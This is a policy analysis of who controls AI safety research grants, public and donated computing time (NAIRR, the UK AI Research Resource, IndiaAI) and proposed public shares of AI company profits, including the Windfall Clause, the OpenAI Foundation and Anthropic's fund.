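Open Philanthropy, a large grantmaker now called Coefficient Giving, recommended a $5 million grant to NSF for this programme, and NSF passed the money on to researchers. The grant was a quarter of the $20 million NSF planned to spend on the programme over 2023 and 2024.

Under NSF's *Safe Learning-Enabled Systems* (2023), the donors, Open Philanthropy and its partner Good Ventures, could observe the review and read unsigned reviews and panel summaries, but they had no vote. Their employees could not take part in any proposal, even by writing a letter of support. NSF usually sent each proposal to three to ten outside experts. A programme officer then made a recommendation, a division director acted on it, and only a grants officer could commit money.

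Recipients have to send NSF annual and final reports, which NSF shares with the donors. Recipients also write a summary for the public, which NSF posts unedited on its website. The two planned application rounds closed in May 2023 and January 2024, and NSF has since archived the call.

### Speed, expertise and peer review

Private grantmakers often claim to be faster. Austin, writing for the grantmaker Manifund, argues that a researcher who hears back a month sooner can often start hiring a month sooner, and cites fast programmes such as the Future Fund as models. In 2026, Astralis Foundation's *Middle Powers and Transformative AI* promised final decisions within eight weeks. Coefficient Giving has aimed to answer first enquiries within two weeks when it grants money directly.

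In these three programmes, though, the private one was the slowest:

| Programme and round | Applications closed | Awards announced | Weeks |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Safety Fund, second | 20 January 2025 | 11 December 2025 | 46 |
| Alignment Project, first | 10 September 2025 | 20 February 2026 | 23 |
| Safe Learning-Enabled Systems, first | 26 May 2023 | 31 October 2023 | 23 |

The comparison is a little unfair to the AI Safety Fund, because its recipients had their money before the announcement and its administrator collapsed mid-round. But donors who rely on a small nonprofit accept the risk that it will collapse. The Alignment Project was also late, since the institute had planned to decide in November. NSF met its six-month target.

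The size and design of a competition seem to affect its speed more than who runs it. The timetable in UK AISI's *Grants* for the smaller Challenge Fund adds up to about ten weeks at most, close to what Astralis promises. A pool of many donors is poorly suited to making grants quickly, since every funder that wants to score the applications can delay the others.

Expertise is a reason to let the companies choose. People who build the most advanced models know which tests would be useful and which weaknesses have already been fixed, and little of that knowledge is public. A government can hire such people. UK AISI has recruited more than 100 technical staff, including senior people from OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and can lend them to applicants as research sponsors. Few governments could afford to do the same. NSF's approach is cheaper because it borrows experts for each proposal, but its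 reviewers may never have worked with a frontier model.

Supporters of peer review want people with no stake in the programme to check the administrator's judgement. This is hard in a small field, because anyone qualified to judge a proposal may be the applicant's friend or rival. The UK institute reduced this problem in an earlier scheme, in which two public research funders led the review of more than 300 applications, with more than 150 external reviewers, according to UK AISI. Having many reviewers makes one person's favouritism matter less, although they may still share a dislike of strange ideas.

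The AI Safety Fund treated peer review mainly as a duty of the applicants, who had to plan how other researchers would check their findings. This helps safeguard the research, but it doesn't check whether the fund chose the right applicants.

### Influence over single awards

A donor influences a single award when its wishes change which applications win. NSF has the strongest protection against this because its donors could only observe the selection. Philanthropists may still have their own links to companies. Open Philanthropy (2017) recommended $30 million for OpenAI and began a partnership with it six years before the NSF programme. Those links would have mattered more if Open Philanthropy had chosen the recipients itself.

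The Alignment Project gives donors more room, because a company that scores applications by its own criteria could pay only for the ones it likes. OpenAI replies that it joined after the competition had begun and experts had reviewed a large pool of proposals, so that its gift simply increased the number of projects the programme could fund. Some rough arithmetic shows what this would mean. If the 60 awards averaged £450,000, the original £15 million would have paid for the top 33, and OpenAI's money would have added about 12 more. The company would have moved the cut-off down the list without changing the order. (The true average may be different, since the total may include cloud credits.)

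This answer is good for one round but weaker for a programme that hopes to be renewed. An administrator that wants a second gift has a reason to avoid awards that would annoy the donor, even if nobody at the company asks it to. Public administrators can feel this pressure too, but they can resist it more easily if they have enough public money to continue without the donor.

The AI Safety Fund's best protection was its written promise that critics could win funding. That promise is hard to test because doing so requires comparing the success rates of critics and other applicants, and the Forum published only the winners. A researcher who plans to show that a donor's model is dangerous might also hesitate to apply to the donor's own association.

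The Forum can reply that its members need to know about such dangers and that it sometimes gives up control. In 2025 it agreed to fund, with the nonprofit Sentinel Bio, a laboratory study of whether AI helps novices with biological work. An independent board of biosafety and security experts was to decide whether and when to release the results. The Forum could use a similar board to choose grants.

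Conflicts of interest can arise without any company money. The AI researcher Yoshua Bengio sits on the Alignment Project's advisory board, and LawZero, a nonprofit he founded, won one of the project's 60 grants. The board also includes the head of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, and a scientist at Google DeepMind. UK AISI asks the advisers to guide the project's direction. There is no sign that Bengio helped to judge LawZero's proposal.

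A ban on grants to advisers' organisations would be a simpler way to avoid conflicts of interest, but in a field this small the programme would lose either some of its best applicants or some of its best advisers. Programmes usually compromise by publishing each adviser's interests and excluding advisers from decisions that affect those interests. NSF's rule was stricter but easier to adopt, because the donors' employees were unlikely to be the researchers it most wanted to fund.

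### Influence over the questions

Donors can also influence which applications researchers write. This is harder to detect than a rigged award, since nobody receives a rejection letter for a proposal that was never in scope. Rules about who judges applications do little to prevent it, because the influence comes before judging starts.

The AI Safety Fund is the clearest case of how a company can stay out of every award decision and still get a list of projects that suits it. The fund's first round required projects to study deployed models, which excluded purely theoretical work and research on models that a company was still testing in private. The announced projects are mostly tests, monitoring tools and studies of misuse, which the donor companies can use directly. These may still be good choices, since governments and independent researchers also need good tests, and $10 million is too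 little to cover the whole field well.

In the Alignment Project, a public body, UK AISI, chose the questions. Its *Our priority research areas* covers how to stop AI systems from carrying out dangerous actions even if they attempt them, and how to design systems that do not attempt them. The winners work in fields as varied as mathematics, economics and cognitive science, and much of their research has no obvious commercial use. OpenAI still had a reason to support it, because the company thinks outsiders are well placed to do exploratory and conceptual work, while research that needs frontier models and huge computing power suits its own staff. OpenAI already liked the institute's agenda, so it could join the pool without needing to change it.

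If many donors do this, funding will concentrate on questions that companies are comfortable with, even when public officials wrote them. Both of the UK institute's questions are technical. A researcher who wants to study how countries outside the United States and China could gain influence over AI development would do better to apply to Astralis, which set aside about $10 million for that subject. Donors that give to several pools can also spread their priorities widely. Schmidt Sciences, which supports both the AI Safety Fund and the Alignment Project, publishes its own research agenda. This lets critics dispute its priorities, and an ambitious applicant might well read the agenda before writing a proposal to either fund.

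NSF's programme shows that donors can help to shape a call for proposals and still not get quite the research they had in mind. NSF based the call on goals that it shared with Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures. The call mentioned two common interests of people who worry about advanced AI: systems that competently pursue unintended objectives, and methods for reverse-engineering a model's internal logic. It excluded work on defending systems against attackers.

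NSF's first announced awards, totaling $10.9 million, went to 11 projects, only about two of which focused on systems that generate text or other content. Most of the others dealt with robots, vehicles, power grids or the mathematics of controlling such machines. American university researchers already worked on these subjects, and reviewers from the same community judged the proposals. An open competition mostly funds existing researchers, so a donor who wants to create a new field may first have to pay people to enter it.

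Donors can most easily narrow the questions researchers study by giving something other than cash. In August 2026 the AI company Thinking Machines Lab offered safety researchers up to $50,000 each in credits for Tinker, its service for training models. Thinking Machines Lab's *Announcing Safety Research Grants* (2026) lists suggested topics, and the company welcomes others. But the credits can be spent only on Tinker. The offer also covers only research on open-weight models, whose internal parameters anyone can download, so a researcher who wanted to investigate a closed model would need a different donor.

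## Who decides which researchers get computing time?

Researchers can spend a cash grant on whatever computing their project needs, but an award of computing time gives them hours on particular machines. Somebody therefore has to judge the project's merit and also match it to the hardware. The owner of the machines often takes part in the matching, so companies that donate compute can be more involved in the decision than companies that donate cash.

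The National AI Research Resource (NAIRR), the American programme that received Microsoft's $20 million in credits, works this way. NSF launched it as a pilot in January 2024. It combines publicly funded supercomputers with donations from more than 25 companies and nonprofits. NSF says more than 800 research projects have used it.

### How a request becomes chip-hours

*Getting Access to NAIRR Pilot Resources* (Dahan, Michael and colleagues, 2026) explains how researchers could apply for chip-hours in January 2026. A chip-hour is the use of one chip for one hour.

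To be considered, a project must involve AI, everyone on the team must work through an eligible organisation in the United States, and the team must make its results openly available. Most of the machines are open to people who are not US citizens.

The team then writes a request of under three pages, about a third of which is arithmetic. Suppose a lecturer has 150 students who each need a powerful chip for 10 hours a week over two weeks, or 3,000 chip-hours in total. On the machine in Dahan and colleagues' example, an hour costs 32 credits, so the lecturer would request 96,000 credits. Researchers who don't know how long their programs will run can first ask for a start-up award, which gives them up to three months on one machine. They hear back about this award within two weeks.

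At least two reviewers read each full request. They look at whether it fits the programme's focus areas, whether the method is feasible, whether the team needs this particular computing and has justified the amount, and whether the team has the experience to start soon. The experience criterion favours teams that have done similar work before, because nobody else can use the hours that a beginner wastes. Newcomers can use the start-up award to produce the evidence that reviewers want.

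A matching committee then assigns the successful projects to machines, and can cut their hours or offer them a different machine. Every organisation that supplies resources, including companies, has a representative on the committee. Teams hear the result within three months and wait another one to three weeks for their accounts. The pilot may have slowed down as it grew. Decisions for the call that opened in May 2024 were due by the end of the month, according to *NAIRR Program*, a page from ALCF, the US supercomputing centre at Argonne. Awards last 12 months, and teams must report on their progress.

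The companies' seats on the committee matter most for research that could embarrass them. Applicants who want only publicly funded machines can ask the programme to hide their request from the non-government partners. But this doesn't help researchers looking for dangerous behaviour in a closed model, because they usually have to reach it through the company that runs it, which may then learn about the project before it starts. Companies have a good reason to be on the committee, because they know their own hardware and how much of it is free. But they could advise on that without seeing what a project hopes to find.

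### Checking and renewing

Programmes have difficulty telling whether a team used its hours well. For *FAIR-Compute*, Zachariadis, Sayed and colleagues (2026) interviewed seven British organisations that run, fund or oversee research computing. They found that the records show how long a team reserved the chips, but not how much useful work the chips did. A team that reserves 1,000 chip-hours and computes for 300 of them therefore looks the same as a team that computes for all 1,000. Because programmes charge for reserved time, users also have a reason to ask for more than they need.

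Some services respond when projects waste computing time. DiRAC, which serves British theoretical physicists and cosmologists, reviews projects whose use falls below set thresholds. These reviews free hours for others but don't show which projects deserve more. One director told Zachariadis and colleagues that the hours a project receives are a poor guide to how much science it produces.

Public ownership did not make the records easy to inspect either. The researchers asked British operators for anonymised logs of past jobs, but no operator could release any on workable terms before the project ended, so they ran their simulations on public data from Anvil, an American university machine that also serves NAIRR. An outside critic who suspected a British facility of favouring certain users would have the same difficulty getting its logs.

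Expert review also takes a lot of work. Operators described allocation reviews that took 60 to 100 hours of staff time, and DiRAC assesses about 67 applications a round, judging the science and the computing case separately. Often, the people who run the machine handle small requests, and expert panels review only the large ones. In the Netherlands, the operator SURF handles small requests for the national supercomputer while the Dutch Research Council evaluates large ones, according to *Allocating Access to Quantum Computing* (2026).

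### The task force's plan for NAIRR

Congress asked for a plan for NAIRR in 2020, and a task force of 12 experts, drawn equally from government, universities and private organisations, delivered one in January 2023. In its report, *Strengthening and Democratizing the U.S. Artificial Intelligence Innovation Ecosystem* (2023), the task force rejected the option of having a single agency run the whole programme. It acknowledged that this would make it clear who was responsible, but argued that one agency would tend to serve its own mission and neglect researchers funded by other agencies.

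It proposed to divide the work among four groups:

- A steering committee of senior officials from several agencies would set the direction and choose the suppliers.
- An office of eight to ten federal staff, which most of the task force wanted to place in NSF, would supervise daily operations.
- A non-government "operating entity" would run the website, write the rules of access and organise the review of requests.
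- Universities, national laboratories and companies would own and run the machines.

Agencies would each give out a share of the credits alongside their own research grants, and everyone else would apply to the operating entity. Its staff would handle requests of up to about $1,000 within two weeks, and its expert panels would meet every quarter to consider larger ones. Its leaders could also hand out 5–10% of all the resources at their own discretion, to respond to an emergency such as a pandemic. That is a lot of discretion for an organisation outside government. In exchange, the operating entity would publish a yearly report explaining why it wanted to add or drop suppliers, and an outside evaluator would examine its performance.

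The task force put the cost at $2.6 billion over six years. Most of that, $2.25 billion, would pay for three rounds of new resources, one every two years. The resources from each round would last six years. Running the operating entity would cost $55–65 million a year.

### What companies donate

The pilot started with public machines that already existed and whatever companies were willing to give. Besides Microsoft's credits, NSF lists offers like these:

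| Donor | Offer |
|---|---|
| NVIDIA | $24 million of time on its DGX Cloud service, plus $6 million of other support |
| Amazon Web Services | Credits for at least 20 research projects |
| OpenAI | Up to $1 million in credits for research on AI safety, evaluations and effects on society |
| Anthropic | Access to its model Claude for 10 researchers working on climate change |
| Groq | Access to its chips for up to 10 research teams |

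The donors chose the form and size of each gift, and some also chose the subject. A safety researcher could ask for OpenAI's credits, while Anthropic's original offer was for climate projects. The dollar values probably overstate what the companies gave up, because an hour on an idle chip costs a cloud company much less than it charges customers.

Large numbers of hours can also make a contribution seem bigger than it is. In 2025, according to MeriTalk, the cloud company Voltage Park promised the pilot one million hours on NVIDIA's H100, a chip widely used for training AI models. That equals about 114 chips running nonstop for a year. The publicly funded machines that Dahan and colleagues list include 1,360 chips of that generation, which could supply nearly 12 million hours a year, although other programmes also use them.

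Donors can stop giving computing time. By January 2026, the pilot listed NVIDIA's DGX Cloud, Amazon Web Services and Google's cloud as "on pause". NSF had by then spent public money to support NVIDIA's donation, through a grant to the San Diego Supercomputer Center to help researchers use DGX Cloud, UC San Diego reported. The pause may mean only that researchers had used up the donation, but new applicants who had prepared projects for DGX Cloud still had to find another service.

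Governments also have preferences about which research they support. In Tech Brew's *A government resource for AI research will get a new operation center*, Brandi Geurkink, who directs the Coalition for Independent Technology Research, argues that researchers using government computers need safeguards against government interests as well as corporate ones. The pilot's 2024 call named climate and AI safety as priorities, whereas its January 2026 list leaves out climate and refers to "interpretability, security and trust". Projects outside the list can still apply, but they get lower priority. Neither list includes a reason for the change, which may have had nothing to do with politics.

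### The new operations centre

In September 2026 NSF chose the San Diego centre and its partner, the Texas Advanced Computing Center, to operate NAIRR. NSF could have chosen a private administrator, because its *Foundations for Operating the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource* (2025) let companies and nonprofits compete as well as universities.

The award is worth $35 million over five years, according to *Strengthening America's AI Ecosystem* (Bruch, 2026). That is $7 million a year, about an eighth of what the task force thought an operator would need, but the centre also has a smaller job. It will build a single website for applicants, support users and coordinate the suppliers. NSF will not pay it to buy or run the researchers' hardware, or to choose suppliers through competitions.

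Separate teams from the pilot, not the centre, still organise the reviews and assign computing time. The centre has a year to propose how it would handle that work and two years to complete any handover, so it may not be fully in charge of allocation until late 2028.

The ban on choosing suppliers makes sense because both centres are suppliers. Vista, a machine at the Texas centre, has 608 of the 1,360 newest public chips on Dahan and colleagues' list. If the centres take over allocation, they will match researchers to their own machines as well as their rivals'. Roles also overlap in other ways because the field is small. Dan Stanzione, who runs the Texas centre, and Michael Norman of UC San Diego both sat on the task force that recommended creating an operator. NSF held an open competition more than three years later, and there is no sign that either man had improper influence over it.

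NSF remains the main check on the centre. The centre works under a cooperative agreement, a type of award in which the agency stays closely involved, and NSF will review its performance after two years. Users will elect the leaders of a forum that can make complaints and suggestions but cannot overrule anyone. The outside evaluator proposed by the task force is now optional, since NSF says only that it "may" support one. Oversight therefore depends largely on NSF's own officials, and the agency has lost many staff.

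No law requires NAIRR to exist. The pilot was due to expire in January 2026, as GovExec (2026) reported, and NSF is now making it a permanent part of its infrastructure. In March 2025, House members reintroduced a bill to establish it formally, and MeriTalk reports that a bipartisan group of senators did the same in 2026. Until Congress passes such a bill, NSF can let the operations award lapse if its priorities change or money runs short.

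### When the company runs the scheme

Researchers can also apply directly to AI companies. OpenAI and Anthropic both offer credits for using their models, and in August 2026 Anthropic announced 10,000 free or discounted accounts for scientific research groups. The company normally runs every part of such schemes itself, from setting the eligibility rules to ending the award. Applying to a company can be much simpler than applying to a government.

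A university can still obstruct a researcher's use of access that a company has granted. Lavinda (2026), in *After the Award*, uses "authorization gap" for the difference between receiving access and having permission to use it. She reviewed the public pages of 15 access schemes as of 19 September 2026 and kept the 10 schemes that met her criteria. AI companies ran six, universities or a consortium ran three, and the tenth was the NAIRR pilot. Each scheme was then coded on ten features in two AI-assisted passes, each made without access to the other's answers.

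Lavinda had expected to find many hidden requirements for universities, but both passes found only three across all ten schemes. Nine of the ten were clear about who could apply. The gaps appeared after the award:

| What the public pages left out | First pass | Second pass |
|---|---|---|
| How long access lasts | 6 of 10 | 6 of 10 |
| Any measure of use or results | 7 of 10 | 7 of 10 |
| Who is liable for how people use the access | 5 of 10 | 7 of 10 |
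| A clear path to use without further action by the university | 8 of 10 | 9 of 10 |

The evidence for the last row is the weakest. The two coding passes agreed on only five of the ten schemes for that feature, and the totals include schemes that were merely unclear. The results also depend on which pages the study captured. For example, it records no duration for the NAIRR pilot, although both the 2024 call and Dahan and colleagues give 12 months. The finding is therefore about what an applicant could learn from the main public pages, and a programme may have settled the matter elsewhere.

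Lavinda also describes her own case at an American university. She had won a shared workspace with 25 accounts and wanted supervised students to use it with public scientific data. University policy required staff to consult the IT department before acquiring any AI product, even a free one. When she did, she received an automatic ticket number. Eighteen days later she had received no decision, no request for documents and no name of anyone who could decide, and the university had still not replied when she published. One case cannot show how common such delays are, but it shows how a company could count an award as delivered while students were still waiting for permission to use it.

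The university has reason to be careful, since it may be responsible for students' data or for a contract that nobody has read. Lavinda wants universities to name who decides and how long a decision should take, but she does not ask for automatic approval. She also wants access schemes to report how many awards lead to actual use, how soon, and whether the work is still going after, say, 90 days. The same reporting would be useful for public programmes, because NSF's count of over 800 projects doesn't show how much each one used.

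### Owned machines in the United Kingdom

The British government pays for whole supercomputers and has universities run them. Its AI Research Resource began with Isambard-AI in Bristol, which has 5,444 chips, and Dawn in Cambridge, which has 1,024.

UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), the main public research funder, awards time on Isambard-AI through several routes. Isambard-AI's *Apply via time awarded by UKRI* lists up to 10,000 chip-hours over three months for researchers, up to 20,000 for small companies, and between 50,000 and 1.4 million for large projects lasting six or twelve months. An award of 1.4 million chip-hours would use about 3% of Isambard-AI's annual capacity. The large awards go to areas such as nuclear fusion, medical research and new materials, and the page's examples do not include AI safety.

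A separate "Innovator" route had 2 million hours to award in blocks of 50,000 to 150,000, according to UKRI. That is enough for 13 to 40 projects. Startup Mag reports that assessors sorted the applications into three tiers. The top tier received hours first, and a partly random draw could decide among middle-tier applications that had passed a quality threshold. A draw saves reviewers from inventing differences between proposals that are about equally good, and it leaves less room for favouritism. UKRI and the science ministry still made the final decisions, so the draw's protection against favouritism depended on their respecting the result.

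Public control also lets ministers use the machines for other goals. According to the University of Bristol's *Isambard-AI supercomputer powers £500m UK Sovereign AI fund*, start-ups backed by a new state investment fund can receive up to 1 million chip-hours each on Isambard-AI. The government may be right to support them, but academic researchers will have fewer hours to compete for.

The AI Research Resource only partly survived the change of government in 2024. That August, a month after taking office, Labour ministers shelved £1.3 billion of computing plans that they said their predecessors had never funded, including about £500 million to expand the resource and £800 million for a new supercomputer in Edinburgh. Isambard-AI and Dawn went ahead because their funding was already committed. Less than a year later, the government reversed course and committed £1 billion to expand national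 computing capacity twentyfold in five years (*Sovereign AI AIRR launch opportunity*, 2025). Ministers also revived the Edinburgh project, and Zachariadis and colleagues expect the new machine to enter service in 2027.

Ministers easily cancelled machines that existed only in a budget. Once a university has installed a machine, switching it off saves little compared with its purchase price, so the programme has some protection until the machine wears out or becomes obsolete.

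### Subsidised rental in India

India subsidises the computing time that researchers rent from private companies. Under the IndiaAI Mission, which the government approved in March 2024, these companies agree to offer their chips at set prices. Start-ups, universities and public bodies apply through a government portal, and the government pays up to 40% of the cost for applicants it approves. In late 2025 the government reported that more than 38,000 chips were available at an average subsidised price of about ₹65 (roughly 75 US cents) an hour.

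This approach adds capacity quickly, because the government doesn't have to build anything, and several suppliers can compete for users. But the number of chips on offer doesn't show how many are in use or who is using them. One start-up, Sarvam, received 4,096 H100s, equivalent to more than a tenth of the 38,000, to build an Indian language model. A few large awards can absorb much of the budget, so the approval process is as important as the price.

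The three ways of supplying compute leave different people in control:

| | Owned machines | Subsidised rental | Donated credits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Example | UK AI Research Resource | IndiaAI Mission | Company gifts to NAIRR |
| Who owns the chips | The public side | Private suppliers | The donor |
| Who chooses the users | Public officials and their reviewers | The government, for subsidised users | Public reviewers, with the donor on the matching committee |
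| What can end access | Old hardware, or no money to replace it | An end to the subsidy, or suppliers leaving | The donor's decision |

Countries can mix these models. In July 2026 the British government, which has its own computing resource, added a call for cloud access, according to *AI Research Resource* (2026).

### Is it cheaper to own a chip or rent one?

British figures give a rough estimate of what it costs to own a chip. The first phase of the AI Research Resource cost £300 million and provided 6,468 chips, or about £46,400 per chip for the whole system. If each chip lasts six years, as the American task force assumed, and electricity and staff add £4,000 a year, it costs about £11,700 a year, whether or not researchers use it.

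Suppose a cloud company rents out a similar chip for £2 an hour. Specialist companies charged about that much in 2025, roughly $2 to $3 an hour for an H100. The renter pays only for the hours used, so the better choice depends on how busy the chip would be.

| Share of hours in use | Owned, six-year life | Owned, four-year life | Rented |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | £1.34 | £1.78 | £2.00 |
| 80% | £1.67 | £2.23 | £2.00 |
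| 60% | £2.23 | £2.97 | £2.00 |
| 30% | £4.46 | £5.94 | £2.00 |

Owning a chip is cheaper than renting one when the share of hours it is in use is higher than F ÷ (8,760 × p), where F is the yearly cost of owning, p is the hourly rent and 8,760 is the number of hours in a year. If the chip lasts six years and the rent is £2 an hour, the two options cost the same at 67% use. The break-even point is 45% at a rent of £3 and 89% at £1.50. Whether a programme saves money by buying therefore depends on future rents as well as on demand from researchers.

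Research computers can be used less than their planners hope. *The National Research Platform* (2025) describes a pool of more than 1,400 chips that American universities share and that UC San Diego leads. Average use was 21% before the platform introduced reservations for one popular type of chip, and rose to 31% afterward. These figures can't be applied directly to the table, because the pool includes many older chips and because a renter also pays for a chip that sits idle during a booking. A government that rents chips by the year to get a discount also pays for any months when they sit idle.

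The choice also affects who gets computing time. An extra hour on an owned chip costs little more than the electricity, so the operator can accept more users when demand is low. The National Research Platform fills idle time with low-priority jobs that it can interrupt whenever a higher-priority user needs the machine. When every hour adds to a bill, the administrator has a reason to turn low-priority users away.

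### Do these schemes subsidise big technology companies?

Critics worry that programmes meant to help academics compete with the largest AI companies end up paying those same companies. In 2021 two American research institutes, AI Now and Data & Society, warned that NAIRR could strengthen the big cloud providers if it relied on their infrastructure. The task force's plan allowed agencies to buy computing time from commercial clouds, and its 12 members included a vice president of Google Cloud. In its 2025 report *Computing Commons*, the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organisation that studies how AI and data affect society, argues that public compute should pursue public goals, and that spending on extra capacity alone may reinforce the companies that already dominate the market.

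Donated credits are a milder case, because the government does not pay for them. The donor still gains when students and researchers learn its tools, and may keep them as customers once the credits run out. A government that owns its machines avoids the cloud companies but still deals with other technology companies. The British government's current page on the *AI Research Resource* lists AMD, Dell, HPE, Intel and Nvidia as partners.

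Defenders of company involvement reply that public hardware is too small and ages too quickly to replace the commercial clouds. *Who Gets to Do Computing Research?* (2026) reports that the compute used to train notable AI models has doubled roughly every five months, and that companies produced nearly 90% of such models in 2024. At that pace, training a leading model would take about 28 times as much compute by the second of the task force's planned purchases, two years after the first. A machine called Zenith has since replaced Cambridge's Dawn, which the government's page still listed in July 2026.

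This is a strong argument if the goal is for universities to train models as large as the companies' own. It is weaker for much of AI safety research, where teams study existing models or train small ones, and a few thousand hours on a slightly older chip can be enough. These projects may benefit more from a public machine that researchers can count on for several years than from brief access to the newest hardware. Research on the most advanced closed models is the exception, because a public machine cannot run a model whose owner will not release it.

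Governments that use private suppliers can reduce the subsidy to any one of them by making credits portable between suppliers. ACCESS, an older NSF programme that allocates time on publicly funded research computers, similarly gives researchers general credits that they can exchange for hours on the machine they prefer. The exchange rates depend on how fast each machine runs standard tests. ACCESS has served more than 2,000 institutions, but the NSF award that funds it ends in 2027.

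## Who should hold and pay out a public share of AI profits?

Researchers use up a grant or a block of computing time within a few years, but a share in an AI company can last as long as the company and may come to be worth more than a government department's budget. Somebody has to own the shares, cast any votes that come with them, decide how much to pay out each year, and be able to change the rules. Companies and politicians have proposed giving these four powers to very different people.

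### The Windfall Clause

In 2020 Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues at Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute proposed the Windfall Clause, a binding promise by an AI company to give away part of its profits if they ever became enormous compared with the world economy. The company would sign it before getting rich, and the share would rise in steps as profits grew, like income tax brackets.

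Suppose a clause takes nothing from annual profits below 0.1% of world output, 1% of profits between 0.1% and 1% of output, and 20% of anything above that. World output is around $120 trillion a year, so a company with $100 billion in profit would owe nothing. A company with $2.4 trillion in profit would owe about $11 billion on the middle band and $240 billion on the top one, together roughly a tenth of its profit.

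Promising early to share windfall profits has a low expected cost, because no company knows whether it will earn them. The promise may also win a company goodwill from its staff and governments. Enforcing it would be harder, because a company with trillions in profit could avoid paying by reinvesting the money or booking it in an affiliate. Someone outside the company would need the legal right to sue.

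The clause also leaves open who would spend the money. O'Keefe and colleagues wanted distribution to be effective, accountable, legitimate and acceptable to the companies, which can't be forced to sign. These aims conflict. If the company chose the recipients, its managers would control $251 billion a year in the example above, more than all the official aid that rich countries gave in 2024. The company could delegate the choice to a separate board, but somebody would have to decide who appoints the board, how much discretion it gets, who can dismiss its members, and whether the people it is meant to help have any say. Giving the money to national governments would settle some of these questions in democracies, but it would enrich the rulers of other countries.

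OpenAI's old structure was similar. It capped investors' returns, at 100 times their money for the first investors, and anything above the cap would have gone to OpenAI's nonprofit. When OpenAI restructured in October 2025, it dropped the cap and gave the nonprofit shares in the company instead.

### The OpenAI Foundation

That nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, held about $167 billion in OpenAI shares and rights to shares at the end of 2025. This made it the largest American charity by estimated assets, according to a New York Times report quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026). During 2025 the foundation gave about $41 million to more than 200 organisations, or 25 cents for every $1,000 it held at year-end.

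That comparison is harsh, because the foundation started the year with only about $14 million and got its shares in the last quarter. In 2026 it committed $1 billion, as the Associated Press reported in Boston 25 News' *Ahead of massive IPOs, AI companies are sketching plans*. That is only 0.6% of its $167 billion in assets. The OpenAI Foundation is not a private foundation, so it does not have to follow the American law that requires private foundations to pay out at least 5% of their endowment a year. On these assets, 5% would be more than $8 billion.

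According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026), the foundation also kept control of the company after the restructuring. It can appoint and remove the company's directors. When the restructuring closed, nearly everyone on the foundation's board also sat on the company's.

The foundation has a conflict of interest because nearly all its wealth is stock in the company it is supposed to supervise. If it paid for research showing that OpenAI ought to delay a model, and the delay cut the share price by 10%, the foundation would lose about $14 billion on its shares, more than 300 times what it gave away in 2025. Even an honest board will find it more comfortable to fund research on disease than research on the harms of its own company's products.

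The foundation's defenders can reply that a safety-minded owner needs control. A charity with a small shareholding could only complain about a dangerous model, whereas the OpenAI Foundation can replace the directors who want to release it. The foundation could reduce the conflict by selling shares and buying other assets, but it would then gain less from the company's future growth, and the sale might lower the share price. US tax law generally prevents a private foundation and its insiders from together owning more than 20% of a company's voting stock. Most public charities are exempt from this limit, so the main outside check on them is the state attorneys general who supervise charities.

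### Anthropic's fund

Anthropic chose a looser arrangement. In October 2026 it committed 5% of its shares to a new Anthropic Public Benefit Fund, subject to stockholder approval (Anthropic, *Investing in the public benefit*, 2026). The board may add another 2% for every 50% increase in the company's value above a set baseline. On its first day of trading in November, the company was worth roughly $1.75 trillion, according to the Associated Press's *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever*, which makes a 5% share worth almost $90 billion.

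The rising share resembles a Windfall Clause, but a Windfall Clause would bind the company, while Anthropic's board can decline to add anything. The formula is also ambiguous because each 50% step could be measured from the baseline or from the previous step. If the company tripled in value, the fund could reach 13% of the shares under the first reading but only 9% under the second.

The fund is a limited-liability company (LLC) that Anthropic owns outright. Anthropic says it chose this form for flexibility, since an LLC can pay groups of people directly as well as donate to charities. It also says none of the shares will fund lobbying or political giving. But an LLC has no minimum payout and discloses less than a foundation does. Brian Mittendorf, an accounting professor at Ohio State University, told the Associated Press that the announcement was more a statement of intent than an action.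 Anthropic has promised details of the fund's governance in the coming months.

Until then, the donor holds the money, chooses the recipients and writes the rules. The fund's shares probably carry no usable votes, because Delaware law generally stops a company from voting its own stock through a subsidiary. Votes would give it little influence anyway. The seven founders control 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters through one special share, and a separate trust elects most of the board, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*. The ordinary shares carry the other 49.9%, so an outside public fund with 5% of them would have about 2.5% of the votes.

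### Proposals for a national fund

Both companies have also suggested that governments hold a stake in AI. In April 2026 OpenAI proposed a public wealth fund, a publicly owned investment fund that would give every citizen a share in AI-driven growth. Noema's *OpenAI Proposes A ‘Social Contract’ For The Intelligence Age* explains the reasoning: if machines do more of the work, more income will go to whoever owns them, so people who live on wages need to become owners too. OpenAI's *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026) calls the company's ideas "early and exploratory". The paper had received more than 400 responses by June.

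A more specific offer followed in July, when the Financial Times reported that OpenAI was discussing giving the federal government 5% of the company and wanted other American AI companies to do the same. The shares could go into a fund modelled on Alaska's, according to Ziady, in *OpenAI in talks to give Trump administration a 5% stake*. They could also go into Trump accounts, the government's new investment accounts for children. Each family would then own its shares, which would make them harder for a later government to take back, but a child born after the shares ran out would get nothing.

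The administration has not settled on either a fund or the accounts. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick reportedly preferred a fund, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent preferred the accounts. When TIME asked President Trump later in the year whether the government might take stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic, he said "I might", according to CoinGape's *Donald Trump Says US Government Might Take Stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic*. As of July, Anthropic had not discussed government ownership with the administration. A deal might need an act of Congress.

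Senator Bernie Sanders introduced the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* on 18 June 2026. The bill would impose a one-time 50% tax, payable in shares, on companies with at least $200 million in annual AI sales. Those with other lines of business would have to split them off. According to the bill's summary, the Treasury would move the shares into a trust fund managed by an Independent Commission for Democratic AI.

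The president would nominate the seven commissioners from a list supplied by Congress, and the Senate would confirm them. No more than four could belong to one party. Besides a chair and vice chair, the commission would include people representing labour, large-fund management, AI safety, privacy and public safety. Commissioners would vote the shares and would have a mandate to promote worker welfare, public safety, fair competition, the environment and financial solvency. The summary lists no terms of office or rule on dismissal, and a president who could fire commissioners at will could strongly influence their votes.

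Special shares at companies like Anthropic create another gap. The tax would take half of each company's equity "in exact proportion", but it can't take half of a single share that carries 50.1% of the votes. If the commission received half of Anthropic's ordinary shares and no part of the special one, it would own half the company but have only about a quarter of the votes.

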